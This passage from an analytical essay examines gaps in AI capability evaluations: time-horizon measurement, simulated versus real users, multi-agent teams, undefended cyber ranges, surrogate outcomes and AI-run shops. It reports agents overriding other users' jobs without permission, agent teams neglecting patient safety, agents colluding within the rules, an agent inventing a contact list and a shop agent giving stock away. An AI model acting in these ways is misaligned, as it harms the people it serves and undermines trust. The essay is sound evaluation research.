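METR and OpenAI probably also measure a task's length differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project. OpenAI estimates how long a task would take a human, which in a company's own research most naturally means someone who knows the code. On tasks from METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same were true at OpenAI, a 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. This correction is rough because the ratio comes from only a handful of tasks, but it could account for most of the gap.

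A third difference concerns tasks that nobody could complete. METR checks that its tasks are solvable. A real request may rest on a false assumption, or the researcher may cancel it halfway through. Suppose a fraction $c$ of requests fail for such reasons, whatever their length. The formula for the predicted success rate becomes:

$$p = \frac{1-c}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The invented model from earlier has a 50% horizon of two hours, an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and $\beta = 1$. If 15% of requests are impossible, its 50% horizon falls to 84 minutes, but its 80% horizon falls to seven and a half minutes. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon at all, because it fails a fifth of even the shortest tasks. Impossible tasks therefore affect comparisons at 80% success far more than comparisons at 50%. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to the argument.

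Something like this seems to be happening at OpenAI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes that Naam's figures imply. In METR's data, the 50% horizon is only four to six times the 80% horizon. Agents' success therefore seems to depend less on task length at OpenAI than in METR's tests, either because some requests fail for reasons unrelated to length or because the work mixes types of task that agents find easy with types they find hard.

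The definition of success also matters. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. METR's agents work without human help. Counting these tasks as successes would make OpenAI's agents look better than they would in a METR test, but counting them as failures would be harsh if the human only gave a one-line answer to a reasonable question.

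Finally, researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. They may keep the tasks they expect it to fail for themselves, which would raise its success rate. As agents improve, researchers may also delegate harder tasks of the same length, which would make progress look slower than it is. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. But OpenAI wrote in the September instalment that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, so harder tasks may explain part of the slow growth.

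After all these corrections, some gap probably remains. METR's experiments on messiness and grading support this, as does Google's safety report on its model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research end to end, although it has automated some components. Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, where a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress, according to Newsroom America. The internal data are a good reason to doubt that a 27-hour benchmark horizon means an agent can do three days of a researcher's work, but they don't establish that the benchmark is wrong by a factor of 33.

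### Evidence that scores understate ability

A model can also fail a test because of an obstacle that has little to do with the ability being tested. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that the developers of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer by looking at its screen, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. If a model completed 20% of the tasks, and bad clicks were the only obstacle in 75% of the rest, a tool that placed the pointer correctly would raise its score to 80%. The true gain would be smaller, since a model that gets past one step may fail at the next. METR also doubts that clicking explains all the failures, because agents did similarly poorly on another benchmark that gave them the underlying structure of web pages.

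A misplaced click is a real failure for someone who wants to use the agent today, but it is little reassurance to someone assessing danger, because a software update could quickly fix it. In open-world evaluations, researchers watch an agent attempt a long task in the real world and read what it did, which is one way to find such obstacles.

A low budget can also hide an ability, as it did on AISI's simulated network. METR says that on its own tasks, it gave models enough computing power for performance to level off. Many public leaderboards don't require this and accept results from different scaffolds, so a low score may come from a weak setup.

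Averages can hide what a model does at its best. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is:

$$1 - (1-r)^k$$

A model with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A benchmark that averages over attempts would report 10%. The 88% figure is relevant for someone who can recognise a success and loses nothing by failing, such as a hacker probing a system that doesn't lock out users after failed attempts, but not when a failed attempt can do serious harm, as in surgery.

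The calculation doesn't apply to every model with a 10% average. A model that always succeeds on one task in ten and always fails on the others would gain nothing from 20 attempts. Most real results include both tasks like these and tasks where the model succeeds only some of the time. On METR's tasks of around two hours, extra attempts could have helped GPT-5 only on the third of tasks where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. An evaluator can show where extra attempts could help by reporting the results for each task separately, without further testing.

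An average over different types of work hides even more. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding for inference, the process of running a trained model. An equal mix of the two would produce a success rate of 52%, which understates the agents' ability at the checks and overstates it at the coding. A company could delegate the checks and keep the coding for its staff. Someone with harmful plans can likewise give a model the parts of a project it does well. Models may also be more persuasive than evaluations show, since most tests of persuasion involve no real people.

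The human interventions at OpenAI also support this point, because they show that an agent that would have failed alone can finish a long task when someone helps it past a difficulty. A test of the agent alone would record a failure, but someone misusing the agent would be there to help. This help adds less if only an expert could give it, because a novice with the same model would still be stuck.

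METR's horizons may also be slightly too low because of how it measures human times. It counts only successful attempts, since people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but this tends to underestimate how demanding hard tasks are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included the failed attempts and found horizons 28% to 47% longer. But it also found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

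### Does tested ability predict untested ability?

The untested share matters less if an evaluator can estimate $q$ from $p$. The best evidence on whether this is possible comes from METR's comparison of time horizons across domains. It used nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software, and estimated horizons from published scores and human completion times. The results describe the leading models in early 2025.

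| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

People who expect tested ability to generalise emphasise growth rates. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, and computer use was improving about as fast as software despite starting far behind. Models did worse on messier tasks, but Kwa and colleagues found no sign that they were improving more slowly on them. On this view, models' weakness on the omitted tasks is mostly a delay. At a doubling time of four months, a model needs 21 months to close a 40-fold gap and 27 months to close a 100-fold one, which fits METR's estimate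 that computer use was about two years behind.

Sceptics emphasise the levels. An evaluator who had tested only software in early 2025 and assumed the same horizon for computer use would have overestimated it by a factor of 40 to 100. Growth rates also vary considerably. If computer use had improved only as fast as Tesla's self-driving, closing the gap would have taken nine to 11 years. Naam argues similarly about office work, where a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months if internal horizons doubled every 3.6 months, but would keep widening if they grew more slowly.

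The sample favours an optimistic reading of the growth rates. METR could include only domains that already had benchmarks, and people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. AI is relatively good at almost all the domains included. OSWorld was the only benchmark in its domain, and METR describes the estimate based on it as highly uncertain. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that none of the benchmarks test. The finding of similar growth rates is therefore fairly strong evidence about other intellectual work on a computer, but much weaker evidence about jobs that depend on social or physical skills.

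Part of the disagreement comes from the unit of measurement. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale has equal steps, so a small change in a benchmark score may reflect a large change in capability, or the reverse. The flat stretch that Fithian found between two and 30 minutes shows that time horizons have the same problem. Fithian analyzed METR's tasks, and the pattern may differ for other tasks. If it also holds for computer use, a model with a two-minute horizon is much closer in ability to one with a 30-minute horizon than the 15-fold difference suggests, and it might catch up quickly.

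In some domains a horizon makes no sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If that trend continued, its success rate would stay above 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long, mostly because longer videos don't make the questions much harder. A similar problem can arise on tasks close to those METR tests. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job should roughly reflect how long the work takes, but it had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 could do the job. METR's researchers say they don't know why.

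If evaluators knew which features of a task make it hard for AI, they could predict how a model would do on omitted tasks. Messiness was an early candidate for such a feature. A later analysis, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR’s time horizon*, used records of agents working on METR's tasks to test several explanations of why agents are so much better at some kinds of task than others. It found little or no support for any of them. The analysis attributes this mostly to limitations of the data and the method, but also treats it as moderate evidence that no simple, measurable property of a task explains the unevenness. Until someone finds such a property, evaluators will usually have to test a model on an omitted task to learn how well it does.

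## What goes unmeasured when a model is tested alone?

Many of the omitted tasks involve other people or AI agents, and it matters which. A model may work with people, such as a customer who has lost the order number or a manager who keeps changing the brief. It may work with copies of itself, as when a company uses 20 instances of one model to write a single program. It may deal with agents that serve other people and have different goals. It may face an opponent, such as a security team, that watches what it does and responds. An agent that runs a shop could encounter all four in a day.

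Each case needs its own test because each can go wrong differently. When a model works with people, the difficulty is often finding out what they want. Copies of a model tend to make the same choice at the same moment. Agents acting for different users can each serve their own user sensibly and still leave the whole group worse off. An opponent can learn to counter a plan that worked before.

### How two competent agents reach a bad result

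Suppose two agents, each working for a different researcher, send jobs overnight to the same computing service. Each can send a moderate batch of eight jobs or a large batch of 12. An agent using the service alone completes every job it sends, so a test of one agent rewards the large batch. When both agents use the service, large batches slow it down and some jobs time out. The table shows how many jobs each agent completes, with agent A's number first.

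| | B sends a moderate batch | B sends a large batch |
|---|---|---|
| A sends a moderate batch | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A sends a large batch | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

Agent A completes more jobs by sending a large batch, whatever agent B does. It completes ten instead of eight if B sends a moderate batch, and five instead of three if B sends a large one. The same holds for B. Both therefore send large batches and complete ten jobs between them, when two moderate batches would have produced 16. Each agent has made the best choice for its own user, so making both of them better at serving their users wouldn't help.

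The incentives change if the agents expect to meet again. Suppose that each sends moderate batches until the other sends a large one, and only large batches after that. If the chance of a further night is always $\delta$, an agent does at least as well by staying moderate when

$$\frac{8}{1-\delta} \ge 10 + \frac{5\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds whenever $\delta$ is at least 0.4. Agents that are likely to meet again thus have a reason to hold back. An evaluator who runs the test for one night can't find out whether they would, and the problem never comes up for an agent on its own.

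*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides such failures into three classes. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, their goals differ, as in the example of the overnight jobs. In collusion, they cooperate when they shouldn't. If the two agents were setting prices for rival shops, both would benefit from not undercutting each other, but their customers would pay more. Better cooperation between agents is therefore not always an improvement, and an evaluator has to decide whose outcome to measure.

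### Working with people

METR measures time horizons on tasks that a model does alone, so a horizon of several months has no clear meaning for collaborative work and doesn't show how much human help the model needs. METR expects that a model that needs help half as often will fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take longer. If ten interventions of 12 minutes become five of 24 minutes, the person still spends two hours. Measuring the time saved would require records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the job themselves.

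Most interactive tests use a simulated user instead of a person. In τ-bench, the model being tested acts as a customer service agent for an airline or an online shop. A second language model plays the customer and follows written instructions, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent talks to this customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow the company's policies. A program then compares the final database with the expected one.

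Other tests simulate colleagues or strangers. TheAgentCompany places an agent in an imitation software firm, where it can message colleagues played by language models to get information. Sotopia gives two characters a scene and private goals, then lets them talk. A language model scores the conversation on several dimensions, including whether each character reached its goal and what happened to their relationship.

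Two research teams have replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 models playing the customer. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. A company that relied on the simulation with the highest success rate would expect about 22 failures per hundred customers, when the rate with people was about 36.

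The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They gave all the relevant information at the start, cooperated when the agent made mistakes and rarely showed real frustration. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Telling a model to behave more like a person does not reliably fix this. When Zhou and colleagues tried it with one model on 50 tasks, some habits became more human, but the model's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

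People also disagreed with the program about what counted as success. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. At a pass rate of 63.6%, they would disagree about roughly 47% of conversations. The overall success rates would still be close, at about 64% for the program and 68% for people, so a reader who compared only the totals would miss the disagreement. Neither verdict is simply right, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the company's policy forbids.

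*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. The study used 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how many times out of five a GPT-4o agent had succeeded with a simulated customer, from zero to five, so its average on the selection was 50%. With people in the United States, its average was 45.2%, only 4.8 percentage points lower, but the gap at each level averaged 15 points. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in only 39.0% on the tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

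Chance probably explains part of the surprising result on the hardest tasks. An agent whose true success rate on a task is 20% has a 33% probability of failing five times in a row, so some tasks that seemed impossible may only have been hard. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%, although three tasks per level are very few. If the result on the hardest tasks holds up, it matters most to a developer who wants to show that a model can't do something, because the agent never succeeded on those tasks with a simulated person but succeeded almost one time in three with real people.

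A simulation also hides differences between users. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of Americans who spoke Standard American English but only 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, and the gap was about 19 points among people aged 55 and over. Results also depend on which model plays the customer. On the full set of 115 shop tasks, switching that model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

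Sometimes the simulated customer doesn't follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports such violations in nearly a quarter of successful runs. If the customer reveals a detail too early, for example, the agent may pass a task it would otherwise have failed. Even a simulated customer that follows its instructions may behave unlike a person.

All the people in these experiments were playing a part. Someone whose own flight is at stake might be angrier or better informed, or might give up, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be larger than either team measured. The results cover only customer service, but they are a reason to distrust simulated colleagues, or simulated targets of persuasion, until someone compares those with real people too.

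### Working with copies of itself

Suppose two copies of a model must each choose between two servers, and each server has room for one job. If the copies receive the same input and always respond to it identically, they will pick the same server every time. If each picks at random, they will pick the same server half the time. Being very good at finding the best server is not enough to make the copies choose different ones.

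*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a larger version of this problem, in which nine agents had to divide themselves between services. A group could complete at most eight requests, and would average 7.40 if every agent chose at random with the best possible probability. Groups of all five models tested left capacity unused. The loss shrank when the agents within a group received different numbers in their prompts instead of the same one. In GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, this hardly changed how often agents chose each service overall, so the improvement came from less correlation between the copies' choices.

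People benefit from responding to the same warning in different ways. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents given the same warning avoided a road that would have been quicker for some of them. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. Two other model families also shifted towards avoiding the road, though less completely. Taking a warning seriously is sensible for a single driver, so an evaluator who tested one agent would probably have given it full marks.

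Teams of copies may also take less care than a single copy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, each made up of one project manager and eight programmers, who could not message each other. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

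No program could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of those 28 would bring the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445. A program that stayed within budget could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half the sepsis cases. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents favoured, which is more a matter of propensity than of capability.

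With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, which means they missed roughly 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Someone who knew how a model behaved alone and how its team behaved on one task still could not have predicted how the team would behave on the other.

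Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Averaged over the models, teams scored 24 points lower, but only four points lower once the analysis controlled for these three behaviours. This evidence is weaker because the language model that labelled the behaviours knew how each run had ended. The behaviours also explained much less of the gap in the news task.

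The experiments with different forms of organisation are more convincing. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down what safe performance required. With this change, teams performed at the level of single agents on the sepsis task. The trouble came from agents keeping to their assigned tasks and leaving others' files alone, which is behaviour evaluators usually want to see.

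A shared group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but not consistently elsewhere. A chat can also spread errors. The AI Village, a public demonstration that the nonprofit Sage started in 2025, gives agents from several developers their own computers and a common chat. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in their first project, but later, while organising an event, they lost time looking for a contact list that one of them had made up. Nobody ran the same projects with a single agent, so the Village's results don't show whether the chat did more good than harm.

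Teams can also do things that a single agent can't. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, point out that OpenAI used a large number of agents working together to obtain its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a famous open problem in mathematics. Srinivasan and colleagues cite one experiment in which teams exploited real software flaws substantially more often than single agents did, and another in which adversaries combined two individually safe models to do harm that neither could reliably do alone. In other research, a single agent often matched a team. But a developer who has tested only one agent on a dangerous task can't rule out that a team of them would succeed at it.

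### Meeting agents that serve other people

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents whose users compete for something. They compared a coordinator, one agent that serves everybody, with a team in which every user has a separate agent and the agents can communicate. In the four settings, researchers' agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers' agents try to get repairs into a shared program before a deadline, a fully booked clinic has to fit in urgent patients, and a group places a joint food order or books a trip. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.

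| Setting and measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Shared program: share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts arriving over several calls: patients handled successfully | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic, with all facts in one call: patients handled successfully | 83% | 71% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did. Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that current models can handle individually, so the teams' shortfall mostly reflects poor coordination. But the coordinator is a demanding standard, because it has every user's request in one place. Some of the gap comes from dividing up information, which would hinder a human team too.

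The teams failed for different reasons in each setting. In the computing-budget setting, fewer agents took part as the group grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, roughly four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher in total value, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would have rewarded agents for overriding other people's wishes.

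In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it committed before the message arrived. Agents honoured the request in 56% to 68% of cases when the message arrived in time, compared with 19% to 36% when it didn't. Messaging didn't always help, though. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that couldn't message each other succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for teams that could. The teams without messaging still shared patient notes and a calendar, which may have been all the communication they needed.

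### Facing an opponent who responds

An opponent, unlike an uncooperative partner, looks for the model's weaknesses and adapts to them. Tests of hacking ability take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence, and in most of these tests nobody defends the network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's ranges, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI noted that the range had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms.

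AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

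Two models can now get through a well-secured network on their own and at low cost, but the test conditions favoured them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network was small and had no real users, and a setup error gave the models better access than AISI had intended. The computers had automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and respond.

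To illustrate how much a security team might matter, suppose that defenders have the same chance $d$ of noticing and stopping an attack in every hour. The chance that an attack lasts the $T$ hours it needs to succeed is then $(1-d)^T$. The table uses invented values of $d$ and AISI's two medians for $T$.

| Hourly chance that defenders stop the attack | GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) succeeds | GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) succeeds |
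|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 45% | 11% |
| 20% | 3% | Less than 0.01% |

Two models with perfect scores on an undefended range could therefore differ greatly against a defended one, where speed matters. Real defenders' chance of success varies from hour to hour, and many organisations have no one watching at night, which puts them near the top of the table. An attacker that expects defenders may also work more quietly and take longer. AISI's test doesn't show how well the models would do this, because they had little reason to work quietly.

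Some of these omissions can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI expects that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore weak evidence that it would be harmless if an expert used it.

### Do ordinary institutions make up for the missing tests?

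Someone could accept all of this and still think that testing models one at a time is enough. People also behave badly in groups, and societies manage this with job descriptions, contracts, audits and courts, without first testing every possible group. On this view, a developer should make sure that a model is competent and well behaved alone, and leave the rest to the organisations that use it. In the overnight jobs example, a rule that nobody may send more than eight jobs would solve the problem.

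The experiments support this view, and the remedies they tested are ordinary management practices. In the clinic, giving every agent three plain instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. Teams with a coordinator succeeded 84.3% of the time, although they might also have improved with the same instructions. With the computing budget, adding an agent to lead the team helped at every team size. In the repair of the shared program, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a leader as with one once every agent knew the release manager's priorities.

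But the remedies didn't carry over from one setting to another. When the researchers reran the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, 46% succeeded with no changes. Letting only a leader place the group order raised this to just 47%, while blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73%. Peer review, a standard safeguard in software companies, did little for the teams on the sepsis task. A company can't tell from a model's individual scores which of these measures it needs, so it has to test the team together with its rules.

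That is feasible when one company runs all the agents, because it can appoint a leader, write the procedures and check that they work before anything important depends on them. These measures mainly address miscoordination. Colluding agents may have good reason to follow the letter of the rules while they collude, and an attacker can simply ignore them. When the agents belong to strangers, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a leader. The block on unread messages worked because it was built into the ordering platform, so users and their agents' developers could not have introduced it without the platform's owner.

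## What goes unmeasured when results take weeks or years to appear?

Evaluators seldom wait to see what an agent's work leads to, and how much they miss depends on what makes a task long.

Some tasks take a long time to do but can be checked quickly. A programmer might spend three months rewriting a company's payroll program, which a set of tests can check in minutes. Other tasks are quick, but nobody learns for a long time whether they went well. A manager may spend two hours choosing between job applicants and need a year to find out whether the choice was good. Some effects also build up over many small actions. One flattering reply from a chatbot has little effect, but a thousand over a year might change how a person makes decisions.

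| Example | Human working time | When the result appears | What a time horizon counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a payroll program | Three months | Minutes after the work ends | A three-month task |
| Choosing between job applicants | Two hours | A year later | A two-hour task |
| Replying to the same person every day | A minute per reply | After months of use | Many one-minute tasks |

METR's time horizon counts only human working time, so a two-hour decision is a two-hour task even if its consequences take ten years to appear. An agent might finish the payroll program overnight, but it would still have to wait a year to see how a new employee's first year went. A model with a three-month horizon could still be bad at judging job applicants, and METR's finding that models trail experts on work without fast feedback makes this more plausible.

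### Using an early measurement in place of a late one

The usual way to avoid the wait is to use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a much later result. Doctors use blood pressure this way because they can measure it within weeks, while a stroke may be decades off. But a surrogate can be badly wrong. Doctors once prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo around 1990. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

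Let $W$ record whether a person received the treatment, $S$ the early measurement and $Y$ the late result. The early measurement can replace the late one if

$$Y \perp W \mid S$$

This condition means that once we know someone's early measurement, $S$, knowing whether they had the treatment tells us nothing more about their late result. The treatment's whole effect has to pass through whatever $S$ measures. The heart drugs failed this condition because they also affected the heart in ways that a count of irregular beats didn't pick up.

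A single measurement rarely captures every route by which a treatment works. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several. They start from older data that contain both the early measurements and the late result, and use them to estimate the average late result for people with any given set of early measurements, $h(s) = E[Y \mid S = s]$. They then calculate this prediction for everyone in the new experiment and compare the two groups:

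$$\text{estimated effect} = E[h(S) \mid W=1] - E[h(S) \mid W=0]$$

This works only if early and late results are related in the same way in the older data as in the new experiment. In a test on a Californian job-training programme, employment during the first year and a half was enough to predict the programme's effect on employment over nine years. That was a favourable case, because the early and late results were both employment.

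A hypothetical university gives half its statistics students a chatbot tutor. It wants to know how the tutor affects results on an exam that students take a year later without AI, but it doesn't want to wait. Its records from earlier years show that 80% of students who passed the weekly exercises also passed the exam, as did 40% of those who failed the exercises. The university uses these rates to predict exam results for students with and without the tutor.

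| | With the chatbot | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the weekly exercises | 90% | 60% |
| Predicted to pass the exam | 76% | 64% |
| Pass the exam, among those who passed the exercises | 60% | 80% |
| Pass the exam, among those who failed the exercises | 20% | 40% |
| Actually pass the exam | 56% | 64% |

The prediction is a gain of 12 percentage points, but the chatbot actually causes a loss of eight. The condition fails because two students who both passed the exercises have different prospects if only one of them had the chatbot's help. Enrolling more students would only make the wrong estimate more precise. A short quiz without AI after four weeks would probably have exposed the problem, because it would measure the effect that the exercises miss.

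Something similar happened in real classrooms when Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students math practice problems. Students with access to a plain GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, when nobody had AI. A second version, instructed to give hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. Because both versions improved practice scores, no one could have told from those scores alone which one would leave students worse off.

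### Simulated businesses and real ones

Running a business involves every kind of delay described above. It takes months of work, a bad order may not lose money until the stock goes unsold, and many small discounts can add up to a loss. A simulation avoids the wait by calculating the consequences. In Vending-Bench, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs an imaginary vending machine, chooses its stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Andon Labs runs the test hundreds of times, which nobody could do with a real shop.

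The Japanese technology writer technews (2026) reports in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* that Andon Labs' Vending-Bench began as part of a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, because a model that can earn money by itself could use the money for aims its developers don't share. Underestimating a model's ability on this test could therefore be as misleading for safety as overestimating it.

In the first results from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), Claude Sonnet 3.5 made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed. In one of these, according to technews, the model tried to contact the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account.

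In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company and Andon Labs tried the same idea with a real shop. In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, under the name Claudius. It searched the web for products, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people restocked the shelves. It lost money, although it was newer than the model that usually made money in the simulation. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

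The original Vending-Bench used an equation to calculate sales from prices and conditions such as the season. The employees who bought from Claudius, by contrast, asked for discounts and got them. When one employee pointed out that nearly all customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes. A grader who read only that conversation would have seen a sensible business decision, but Claudius was offering the codes again within days.

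Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared in a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Technews writes that the leading models could run the machines profitably by the end of 2025. A developer who took the spring losses as evidence that models couldn't earn money would have been wrong within the year.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the models. They also had better tools and a procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and many customers had grown tired of pressing for deals. When Wall Street Journal reporters took over as customers, they talked Claudius into giving everything away, according to Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*.

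In the second phase, the number of discounts was also a misleading surrogate for later profit. Anthropic added another agent as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius from being so generous, and the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But the new executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which lose the entire price of an item instead of part of it. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of the executive.

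In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a full-sized shop in San Francisco. It gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a three-year lease. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely.

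The founders were right. SFGate visited in September and found that the shop had $60,000 left and that its revenue was far below the cost of running the model (quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). The shop had used up about $8,000 a month, and at that rate the money would run out roughly a year into the lease.

Some of Luna's failures could only have appeared after weeks of operation. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. A test in which Luna had to write a policy, or apply one from its instructions, would have missed this failure.

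Something similar happened at a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona started with $21,000 in April 2026, and by mid-May had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000. It had bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of Andon Labs' staff said Mona placed such orders because the model's limited memory made it forget what it had already bought. That may be right, although Backlund and Petersson found no clear link in their simulation between a model's breakdowns and when its memory filled up.

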